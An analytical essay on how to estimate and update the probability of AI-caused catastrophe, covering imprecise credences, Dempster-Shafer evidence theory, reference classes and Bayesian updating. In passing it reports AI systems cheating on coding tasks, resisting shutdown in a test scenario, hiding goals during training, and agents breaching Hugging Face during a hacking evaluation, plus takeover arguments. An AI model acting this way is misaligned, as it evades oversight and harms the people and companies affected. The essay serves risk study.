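People's choices give some support to the idea of ranges. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. The choices make sense if these people have a credence in blue that spans the range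 from 0 to 2/3 and dislike betting at unknown odds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that they may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown odds.

A range is often enough for a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, a minister whose credence ranges from 2% to 40% should take it, and a more exact figure wouldn't change her decision. If her credence ranges from 0.1% to 40%, the range falls on both sides of the threshold, and she needs a further rule for choosing.

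### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no such rule is acceptable. Suppose you know you will be offered two bets in a row on whether it will rain tomorrow. With Bet A you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With Bet B you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. You care only about money, and you will learn nothing about the weather between the two offers. If you take both bets, you gain $5 whether or not it rains.

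Bet A has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B does if it is above 40%, so anyone with an exact credence will take at least one of them.

But suppose that your credence runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth between minus $5 and $12.50 on average, and bet B between minus $7.50 and $10, so you may take or leave each one. If you leave both, you give up a certain $5, much as the victim of a Dutch book accepts a certain loss.

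You could avoid this by always betting as if your credence were at the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that if your evidence is too vague to fix your credence at 45%, it is also too vague to fix the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. Another suggestion is that refusing Bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so you then accept Bet B. Elga objects that by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident of rain, even though you had learned nothing about the weather.

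Elga also rejects the suggestion that you should plan ahead and take Bet B if you have refused Bet A. When the second offer comes, Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not you refused Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact credences. He doesn't claim that the evidence always picks out one credence for everybody, so two rational people might still have different exact numbers.

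In reply, Chandler showed that at least one rule for choosing with imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged that a rule of this kind does forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They defend rules that permit a person to refuse both bets, and point out that Chandler's preferred rule has strange results in other cases.

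The two bets show that people whose belief is a range have to be careful when they make a series of choices. A government with a very wide range might reject a safety measure in March and a plan to speed up the use of AI in June, even if passing both would have left the country better off however AI turned out. But this is a problem about how to choose, and it gives you no evidence about what is in the stranger's bag, so 54% is just as arbitrary as before.

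The dispute has practical consequences. In a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a contributor linked to Elga's paper and agreed with it. The contributor was therefore not worried by an argument that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to any other, since that argument relies on imprecise credences.

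### Learning from a very wide range

Someone who wants to express complete ignorance about whether AI will cause a disaster might adopt the widest possible range of probabilities, from 0 to 1. Suppose she then gets evidence that is ten times as likely if a disaster is coming as if one isn't. She updates each probability in her range by multiplying the odds of disaster by ten, so 50% becomes 91%, 1% becomes 9%, and one in a million becomes about one in 100,000.

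But her range includes numbers as close to 0 as you like, and a small enough number is still close to 0 after it is multiplied by ten. Her range therefore still runs from 0 to 1, however much evidence of this kind she gets. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

If she starts with a narrower range, enough evidence will narrow it further. The same evidence first widens a range of 1% to 50% to between 9% and 91%, but after three independent pieces of equally strong evidence, the range is 91% to 99.9%.

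The statistician Peter Walley accepted that nobody who starts with the range 0 to 1 can learn from evidence, but thought slightly narrower ranges could give reasonable results. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that the range 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) holds that this failure to learn, called inertia, is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* suggests that inertia is quite general.

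Even if most ranges avoid the problem, someone has to decide where the range begins. If the lower end of the range in the example had started at 0.01% rather than 1%, three pieces of evidence would have raised it to only 9%. It is hard to see how evidence about AI could favour either starting point, so the person has to make the same sort of arbitrary choice that using a range was supposed to avoid.

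The width of a range doesn't measure the weight of the evidence either. Your range for a coin's chance of landing heads could be wide because you have never seen it tossed, or because two equally reliable witnesses told you it favours opposite sides.

### Belief and Plausibility

Some researchers therefore propose reporting the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance as three separate numbers. Lohn (2026) recommends this for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He bases it on a theory of evidence developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. He thinks probability works well for randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, but badly for ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides. He thinks ignorance is the main problem with AI.

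His example combines the two. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. How confident can you be that the next roll will come up a star?

You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Lohn capitalizes the word because he uses it as a technical term for how strongly the evidence supports a claim. You also know that two sides are blank, so at most four have stars, and the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. If someone insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

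Lohn writes such a state of evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any such Belief is the lower limit of some set of probabilities, so we can often treat the die's Belief of 1/6 and Plausibility of 4/6 as the ends of a range. Lohn warns that this reading can fail once an analyst has combined conflicting expert opinions.

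Lohn applies the triplets to a study in which a group worried about AI gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 0.25, while a group of sceptics gave it 0.001. The figure of 0.25 might have meant any of these:

| What the expert might mean | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know the odds, and they are one in four | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
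| I know almost nothing, and the little I know leans against | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| I have some evidence for it and none against | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the expert uses the word "probability" for what Lohn calls Belief, and the formula turns it into a probability of 1.

The two groups might have had the same Belief. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about how much evidence there was against it, and so about how much they didn't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the groups probably differed about the case for catastrophe as well, because the worried group gave more weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction.

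Lohn's formula for converting a triplet into a probability is also questionable. It divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence, so the 0.25 in the second row of the table comes from the ratio between two tiny amounts. If we split the ignorance equally instead, the probability in that row is almost 0.5. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

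### Combining experts who disagree

The theory also has rules for combining evidence from several sources. Lohn imagines two experts who give catastrophe 0.15 and 0.2. Suppose that both claim to have no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other and sorts the results:

- Both experts point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
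- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

The rule then discards the contradictory 0.29 and divides the other two results by the remaining 0.71, so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, for catastrophe and 0.958 for no catastrophe.

The answer is lower than both experts' figures because the rule treats the experts as independent sources of strong evidence against catastrophe, and two such sources provide stronger evidence than one. But experts on AI have often read the same papers and studied the same systems, so an analyst who used the rule on them would count much of the evidence twice. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests a method similar to averaging.

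The result also depends on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If the analyst keeps the original triplets but treats each expert as only 30% reliable, the Belief is 0.078 and the Plausibility 0.58. The same estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore produce a combined Belief of about 4%, 8% or 32%.

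The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, a critic of the theory who wrote *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), devised a well-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. In the R Project's version, *Zadeh Example*, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. The rule multiplies the two 1% chances to get 0.0001, discards all the other combinations as contradictory, and divides by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

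Suppose one AI expert is 99% sure of extinction, another is 99% sure of lasting prosperity, and both give the remaining 1% to AI progress stalling. Combining their beliefs with Dempster's rule gives a 100% belief that progress will stall, because that is the only outcome both consider possible.

This result is partly due to the inputs. Each doctor reserved nothing for ignorance and completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. If each had reserved 10% for ignorance and reduced the other figures to match, the rule would have given meningitis and concussion a Belief of about 0.47 each and a tumour about 0.01. Multiplying the doctors' original figures together under ordinary probability theory would also have made the tumour certain.

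An alternative, Yager's rule, counts contradiction as ignorance instead of discarding it. For Lohn's two experts, it gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The choice of rule matters most when experts are completely opposed. If one gives catastrophe 0.99, the other gives it 0.01, and neither admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule produces [0.5, 0.5, 0], the same as for a fair coin. Yager's rule produces ignorance of 0.98, which seems to describe much better what a listener has learned from them.

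### What the extra numbers add

If an expert's 0.25 means the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], more research would do little to change it. If it means [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], research might change it completely, and paying for that research could be a policymaker's best response.

Lohn calls the variety of rules, with their "strange and varied outcomes", an important shortcoming of his proposal. He also admits that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility, so switching might make their answers less accurate. His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly.

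However, Plausibility may be hard to communicate. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI could lead to "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so to stronger policies. But any outcome that nobody has evidence against has a Plausibility of 1, including AI curing every disease. A headline describing human extinction as "99.7% plausible" would mislead readers far more than one giving somebody's estimate that its probability is 10%.

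Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, describe a simpler method, in which an evaluator gives a probability or a range and labels the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They write about hiring software, but the method would also suit p(doom). "About 10%, on weak knowledge" would fit in a headline, and few people would mistake it for a measured frequency such as a crash rate.

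Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that probability is still the most common way to represent uncertainty in risk management. They treat ignorance as a separate category, for cases where people don't know the possible outcomes or what could cause them. In their view, even a range would then have no real meaning. Some people's uncertainty about AI may be like this, and they would do better to describe it in words.

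None of these methods supplies the numbers that go into it. Whether an expert writes [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which takes two judgments, or "25%", which takes one, the expert has no measurement to point to. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend breaking a disaster into causal steps and questioning experts about it in a structured way, with attention to their calibration. That should improve judgments about the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems will pass a certain test by next year, because experts can find out how often they were right, but they will get no such feedback about extinction.

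## What can count as evidence about something that has never happened?

An engineer can defend a 10% chance of rocket failure by pointing to launch records. No such records exist for extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no other evidence is good enough to support a 10% estimate of that risk. Their essay, first published in 2024 as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, asks readers to imagine that the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without asking for the evidence.

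They limit their conclusion to public policy, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't object to academics making such forecasts. But the flaws they describe would weaken anyone's estimate, whatever its purpose.

### Induction, deduction and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count past cases (induction), calculate from a theory (deduction), or ask people to trust her judgment.

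Forecasting by induction requires records of past cases. In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they turned six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with this figure, which anyone could check by repeating his calculation. A *reference class* is the set of cases that a forecaster counts, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI has no reference class. They consider animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people uninformative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) or lose control of it.

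Narayanan and Kapoor's example of deduction is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Nobody has a theory of AI that allows such a calculation. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many operations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions very weak, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

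The remaining source of evidence is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament on existential risk, and found mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. For instance, forecasters suggested that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

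If a forecaster can't explain her estimate, her record supports it only if she earned that record on similar questions. We wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year just because she had called many elections correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same applies to forecasts of extinction from AI, and they add that the usual scoring methods hardly penalise forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers.

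### Why asteroids are easier

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid driving humanity extinct, even though this has never happened. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become less frequent with size in a regular pattern, so scientists can extend the pattern to asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit the earth. To estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, they use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions about physics to calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture.

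So a good estimate is possible without a precedent, but it depends on whether anything connects the cases people have seen to the one they haven't.

A long record isn't always enough to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls fit a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by about the same factor. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The trend holds over a roughly thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation assumes that it continues for a further factor of ten million. If the trend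 bends down very slightly, the true figure could be a thousand times lower. Its slope also changed a lot over the 50 years.

Counting smaller AI disasters, such as those in the forecasting project that Harford describes, will help us learn about extinction if they have the same causes as larger disasters would. But a hospital's AI system could kill a thousand people by giving them the wrong doses, and we might learn nothing from that about whether AI could take control from humanity.

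Even for asteroids, titotal points out, the records give only the chance that one is heading for us, not the chance that we would deflect it. Scientists can at least estimate the first chance separately. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this isn't possible for AI, because there would be no AI without human activity. A p(doom) always includes a guess about what people will do, and a warning based on it might change what they do.

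### Choosing the past cases

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a particular fifty-year-old man will die this year. He smokes, runs marathons and lives in Glasgow. Smokers, marathon runners and Glaswegians all have different death rates. The insurer could look for men who share all three traits, but this man also has a brother with heart disease and a dangerous job. If the insurer keeps adding details, the group will shrink to this one man, and there will be no past deaths from which to calculate a rate.

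Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is an obvious difficulty for anyone who defines probability as frequency, but the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects the other accounts of probability too. Someone who defines probability as degree of belief still faces it, even though she doesn't have to count anything. If she allows any consistent set of credences, she can't advise anyone which to hold, and if she thinks credences should fit the known frequencies, she has to choose which frequencies. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) accepts Hájek's point and concludes that the real question is what facts about the world should constrain our credences.

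According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, such as a bank with a million loan applicants, but can't solve it for a single individual. The same limit applies to extinction from AI, which is also a single case.

The choice of class greatly affects the probability we get. Laplace's rule, an old way to turn a count into a probability, adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening next time. The counts below are rough, but they illustrate the problem.

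| Reference class | Record | Chance it suggests for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | They last very roughly a million years each | About 1 in 10,000 per century |
| Technologies that people feared would ruin the world (say 100) | No human extinctions | About 1% |
| Industrial revolutions (counting three) | No human extinctions | 20% |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago (counting four) | All extinct | 83% |

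The 20% is higher than the 1% only because it is based on three past cases rather than a hundred. Nobody has found that industrial revolutions are more dangerous than other technologies. The middle two rows also share a weakness, because any list of past cases that people compile will contain no human extinctions, however dangerous the past was.

People who disagree about AI tend to choose different reference classes. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues for a very low probability from the history of scientific and industrial revolutions. Each began with a burst of innovation, then slowed long before it produced anything like superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to later work by Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the comparison. The project's writers expect AI, unlike steam engines, to start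 improving itself within two to ten years. Whether past technologies are a good guide depends partly on whether they are right. So people need a view about how AI will develop before they can choose a reference class, even though that is much of what they hoped to learn from it.

### Replies to the three-way argument

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the uniqueness of AI extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind". No event is exactly like any earlier one. Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, gives the example of Greece leaving the eurozone. In 2015 no country had ever left, but forecasters could treat it as a negotiation that might fail or as a state withdrawing from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much less like past events, which seems right. But if the difference is one of degree, the past should still provide weak evidence about AI. Their claim that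 history offers qualitative insights but can't support a precise number is more defensible.

Forecasters have also had some success without a clear reference class. In December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% a few days later, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing predictions that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is only one case, and troops massing on a border are easier to interpret than the evidence about AI. But the forecasters had no table of similar invasions to consult, and they still revised their estimates sensibly as evidence came in.

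People who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, as Gold did when he warned of "serious risks". Narayanan and Kapoor also make one when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The demand for evidence therefore applies to their prediction too, though this doesn't justify anyone's estimate of 10%.

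Forecasters' records on smaller questions about AI may also count as evidence. If someone has repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improves, we have a reason to doubt their understanding of it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at predicting AI milestones is measurable and useful. Going from predicting milestones to predicting what superintelligent AI would do is still an extrapolation, but a smaller one than going from predicting elections to predicting what aliens would do.

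### Dividing the claim into parts

Another reply is to divide the unprecedented claim into parts, since some of them may not be unprecedented. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* lists the steps in one common argument about superintelligent AI:

- It will pursue goals of its own accord.
- Training will give it goals that differ from what people want.
- It will hide those goals during training.
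- Once people put it to use, it will act on them.
- The results will be bad, perhaps as bad as extinction.

Researchers can study weaker versions of most of these steps now. They can train a model to do one thing and check whether it has learned to do something slightly different, or test whether it behaves worse when there are signs that nobody is watching. The whole list also assumes that superintelligent AI will exist, and there is some evidence for that too. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* argues that each generation of OpenAI's models has been more intelligent than the last, so at some point one will exceed human intelligence. This is an ordinary induction from a trend, and people can dispute it as they would any other.

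The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. Suppose research somehow showed that the first four steps each had a 90% chance. Together they would have a chance of about 66%. But if the last step's chance could be anywhere from 1% to 90%, the total could still be anywhere from under 1% to about 59%, so testing the early steps can't make up for complete ignorance about the last one.

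Evidence about a single step can do more to lower the estimate than to raise it. If research showed that one step had only a 2% chance, the whole chain couldn't have more than a 2% chance, however likely the other steps were. The total risk could still be higher, because AI might cause a disaster by some other route. But a sceptic could make real progress towards justifying a low credence by showing that a step shared by most routes is very unlikely.

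Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won, and the likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he is more likely to survive the later ones. If his chance at each stage had been 80%, his overall chance would have been 26%. Similarly, if an AI system did hide its goals during training, we should become more confident that those goals differed from ours and that it would later act on them.

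### Theory without data

Nobody can test the last step directly, so people who expect disaster rely on theory for it. Some critics think that theory on its own is hardly evidence. The philosopher David Hume anticipated them when he advised people planning practical affairs never to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because some event was sure to upset their reasoning.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring this objection against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The critics write for Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that people accuse them of working to destroy the world. The book argues that current training methods will give AI strange preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. It predicts that such an AI, once powerful enough, would kill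 everyone as a side effect of pursuing what it wanted.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory that has evidence behind it and makes predictions about current AI systems. They admit that demanding to see a murderous superintelligence would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, including an Anthropic model that cheated on coding tasks and several models that let a person die in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. They think this behavior looks just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and self-preservation are very human failings, so the same cases fit a theory of human drives better.

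The two sides also disagree about whether an AI's good behaviour is evidence of good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that by this reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. We can't rule that out by looking at the cookies, they say, but we should find it implausible without a specific reason to suspect it.

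The cookie example is less helpful than it looks. People have eaten a great many cookies from colleagues, and almost none were poisoned, so we have an excellent reference class. We have none for AI systems powerful enough to get away with harming us. And if the colleague were on a trial period and knew that anyone unfriendly would lose the job, we could infer less about his character from his cookies. But they still wouldn't be evidence that he was a poisoner, and Barnett and colleagues are right that training for friendliness doesn't show that a model is secretly hostile.

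Some people who fear AI reply that their theory is no less testable than its rivals. If the optimistic and pessimistic theories both predict that today's chatbots will mostly be friendly, then friendly chatbots don't support one theory over the other. That is correct, but a theory deserves more credit if its supporters say in advance what would count against it. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said their view had always allowed for it.

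The main argument for relying on theory is that waiting for data might be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the methods have to work "on the first try" once it is. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp boundary between these two periods. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but nowhere near powerful enough to take over the world. If AI passes through a long stage like that, people can find and fix problems along the way, as OpenAI did between its first GPT model and GPT-5.

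So the two sides disagree partly about how AI will develop, not just about what counts as good evidence. People who wait for data will probably get it in time if AI becomes powerful gradually. But if that happens suddenly, the most useful data may arrive too late, leaving them with only theory to go on.

A theory can justify a forecast of something that has never happened. A comment on *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. If they saw one the size of the moon heading straight for them, they would have every reason to expect extinction, because they know enough physics to work out what will happen. The essay's author agrees, but denies that AI is a similar case. The aliens have tested their physics on falling stones and orbiting moons and all agree on how a collision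 works, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about what the mechanism is.

The best way to judge theoretical arguments about AI seems to be by how well their theories have succeeded in cases that people can check. Success there gives us some reason to trust a theory in cases that people can't check. The theory of "alien drives" has a little support from models that learned things their makers did not intend. It has far less support than the theories of physics, so it is a much better reason to take the danger seriously than to hold a precise or extreme credence. The same goes for the theory that people will always be able to fix problems as they come up.

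### One event, several updates

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests for evaluating them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that they got in through a previously unknown flaw, and that Hugging Face's security team and Hugging Face's own AI agents detected them.

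We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much this event should change someone's mind if we can supply their prior and the likelihood ratio. The prior is their credence in the claim before the event. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the event is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that in June someone had a credence of 5% that advanced AI will be hard to control, and she thinks a breach like this was twice as likely if it will be. Of 1,000 equally likely worlds consistent with what she knew in June, AI is hard to control in 50. Suppose the breach happens in 20 of those 50 worlds (40%) and in 190 of the other 950 (20%). Once she learns of the breach, she knows she is in one of these 210 worlds. AI is hard to control in 20 of them, so her new credence is 20/210, or about 9.5%.

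Only the ratio of the 40% to the 20% matters, so 4% and 2% would give the same answer. Using odds is quicker. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and doubling them gives 2 to 19, which is again a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

Her p(doom) is a different number, because AI could be hard to control without killing everyone. If she gives extinction a 20% chance when AI is hard to control and a 0.1% chance when it isn't, the update raises her p(doom) from about 1.1% to about 2.0%.

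The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has measured the ratio of two. Other ratios give very different results from the same prior:

| How many times likelier the breach was if AI is hard to control | Credence after the breach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 34% |

The people who wrote about the breach gave reasons that fit different rows, though they didn't publish likelihood ratios. The economist Joshua Gans's account in *It's worse* (2026) suggests a high ratio. He had been an optimist who argued that society should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI down, but after reading an independent analysis of the breach, he decided that the evidence had arrived, much sooner than he had imagined.

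Marcus gives reasons for a lower one, although he also calls the breach a wake-up call and wants companies to slow down or pause. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack. By his account, the system was only trying to cheat on a test and hadn't invented a goal of its own. Something may go wrong when a company tells a system to hack and removes its safeguards, even if AI is fairly easy to control.

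Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that test results and expert assessments had already given people reason to expect that the best models could carry out such an attack. This limits how much the breach can raise the credence of anyone who was paying attention. After an event, a person's credence in a hypothesis can be at most her prior credence divided by the probability she had given the event. If she had given such a breach a 50% chance, her credence that AI is hard to control can rise from 5% to at most 10%, even if she thinks the breach was certain to happen in a world where that is true. If she had given it a 10% chance, her credence could rise from 5% to as much as 50%. Gans had more room to change his mind because he was more surprised.

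The ratio can also be below 1. The economist Noah Smith had just raised his p(doom) tenfold when he discussed it with Liron Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, yet he thinks incidents of rogue AI make doom less likely. His reasoning may be that a frightening but limited incident prompts governments and companies to act before a worse one. Smith could accept that the breach makes AI look harder to control and still conclude that extinction has become less likely.

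In another interview with Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist) said he expects events far crazier than the breach but still puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at "literally zero". If the prior is zero, the ratio makes no difference, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The ratio also depends on how we describe the event. "AI agents attacked a company" sounds much more likely in a world where AI is hard to control than in one where it isn't. The difference seems smaller for "Agents that OpenAI had set to work on hacking problems, with some safeguards off, attacked a company, which caught them." The fuller description is better, because a person should update on everything she knows. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) quotes an expert who said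 that what happens inside the leading AI companies now affects everyone outside them. That is a good reason for the public to care about the breach, but it would be true whether or not AI is hard to control.

She should also count the events that don't make the news. Barnett and colleagues stress that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. If she thinks this record is half as likely in a world where AI is hard to control as in one where it isn't, and she hasn't already taken it into account, it cancels the effect of the breach and her credence returns to 5%. But if she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the record would look much the same in both worlds, its ratio is close to 1 and her credence stays at about 9.5%.

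### Agreeing on the ratio beforehand

People with different priors normally move closer together as they see more evidence. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* explains why this may not happen with AI. Another year without a catastrophe fits both the theory that AI will eventually kill us and the theory that it won't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and everyone keeps roughly the credence they started with. More dramatic events can move people's credences further apart. Suppose one person has a credence of 50% that AI will be hard to control, and thinks the breach is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Another starts at 5% and thinks the breach is only a third as likely if it is true, perhaps because the attack was clumsy and the defenders caught it. The first person's credence rises to 75% and the second's falls to 1.7%.

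The essay treats this as permanent unless the two sides can agree on warning signs. They would have to agree that some event, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, must come before a disaster. They would also have to agree in advance whether seeing it should make them more or less worried. Ordinary observations could then start to settle the matter.

If our two people both accepted a ratio of 3 for a certain kind of test result, and four independent tests all came out that way, the first would go from 50% to about 99% and the second from 5% to 81%. They would still differ, but both would think that AI was probably hard to control. If the tests kept coming out the other way, both would become less worried. But after an event like the breach, each side can choose the ratio that suits its existing view, and nobody can easily show that the choice was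 wrong.

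## What would justify being nearly certain, in either direction?

The four test results that would take one person from 5% to 81% would take someone who started at one in a million only to about one in 12,000. If all four results pointed the other way, someone who started at 99.5% would still be at 71%. People can keep an extreme credence despite a lot of contrary evidence, so they need very good reasons for adopting it.

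### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that everyone will die if any group "anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

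They don't claim to know when this will happen, or even what the headlines about AI will look like in two years. But they think some outcomes are an "easy call" even when the path to them is very hard to predict. A beginner playing against the best chess program can predict that she will lose, even though she can't predict the program's moves. If she could, she would play as well as it does.

Even if training gives AI strange preferences, as they theorize, their case also requires those preferences to be fatal to people. They argue that an AI that wants almost anything can get more of it by using more matter and energy, and that people are in the way. It could kill people without hating them, as a farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs. Their case also requires that the AI be able to defeat people, and that people have no chance to learn from a first failure.

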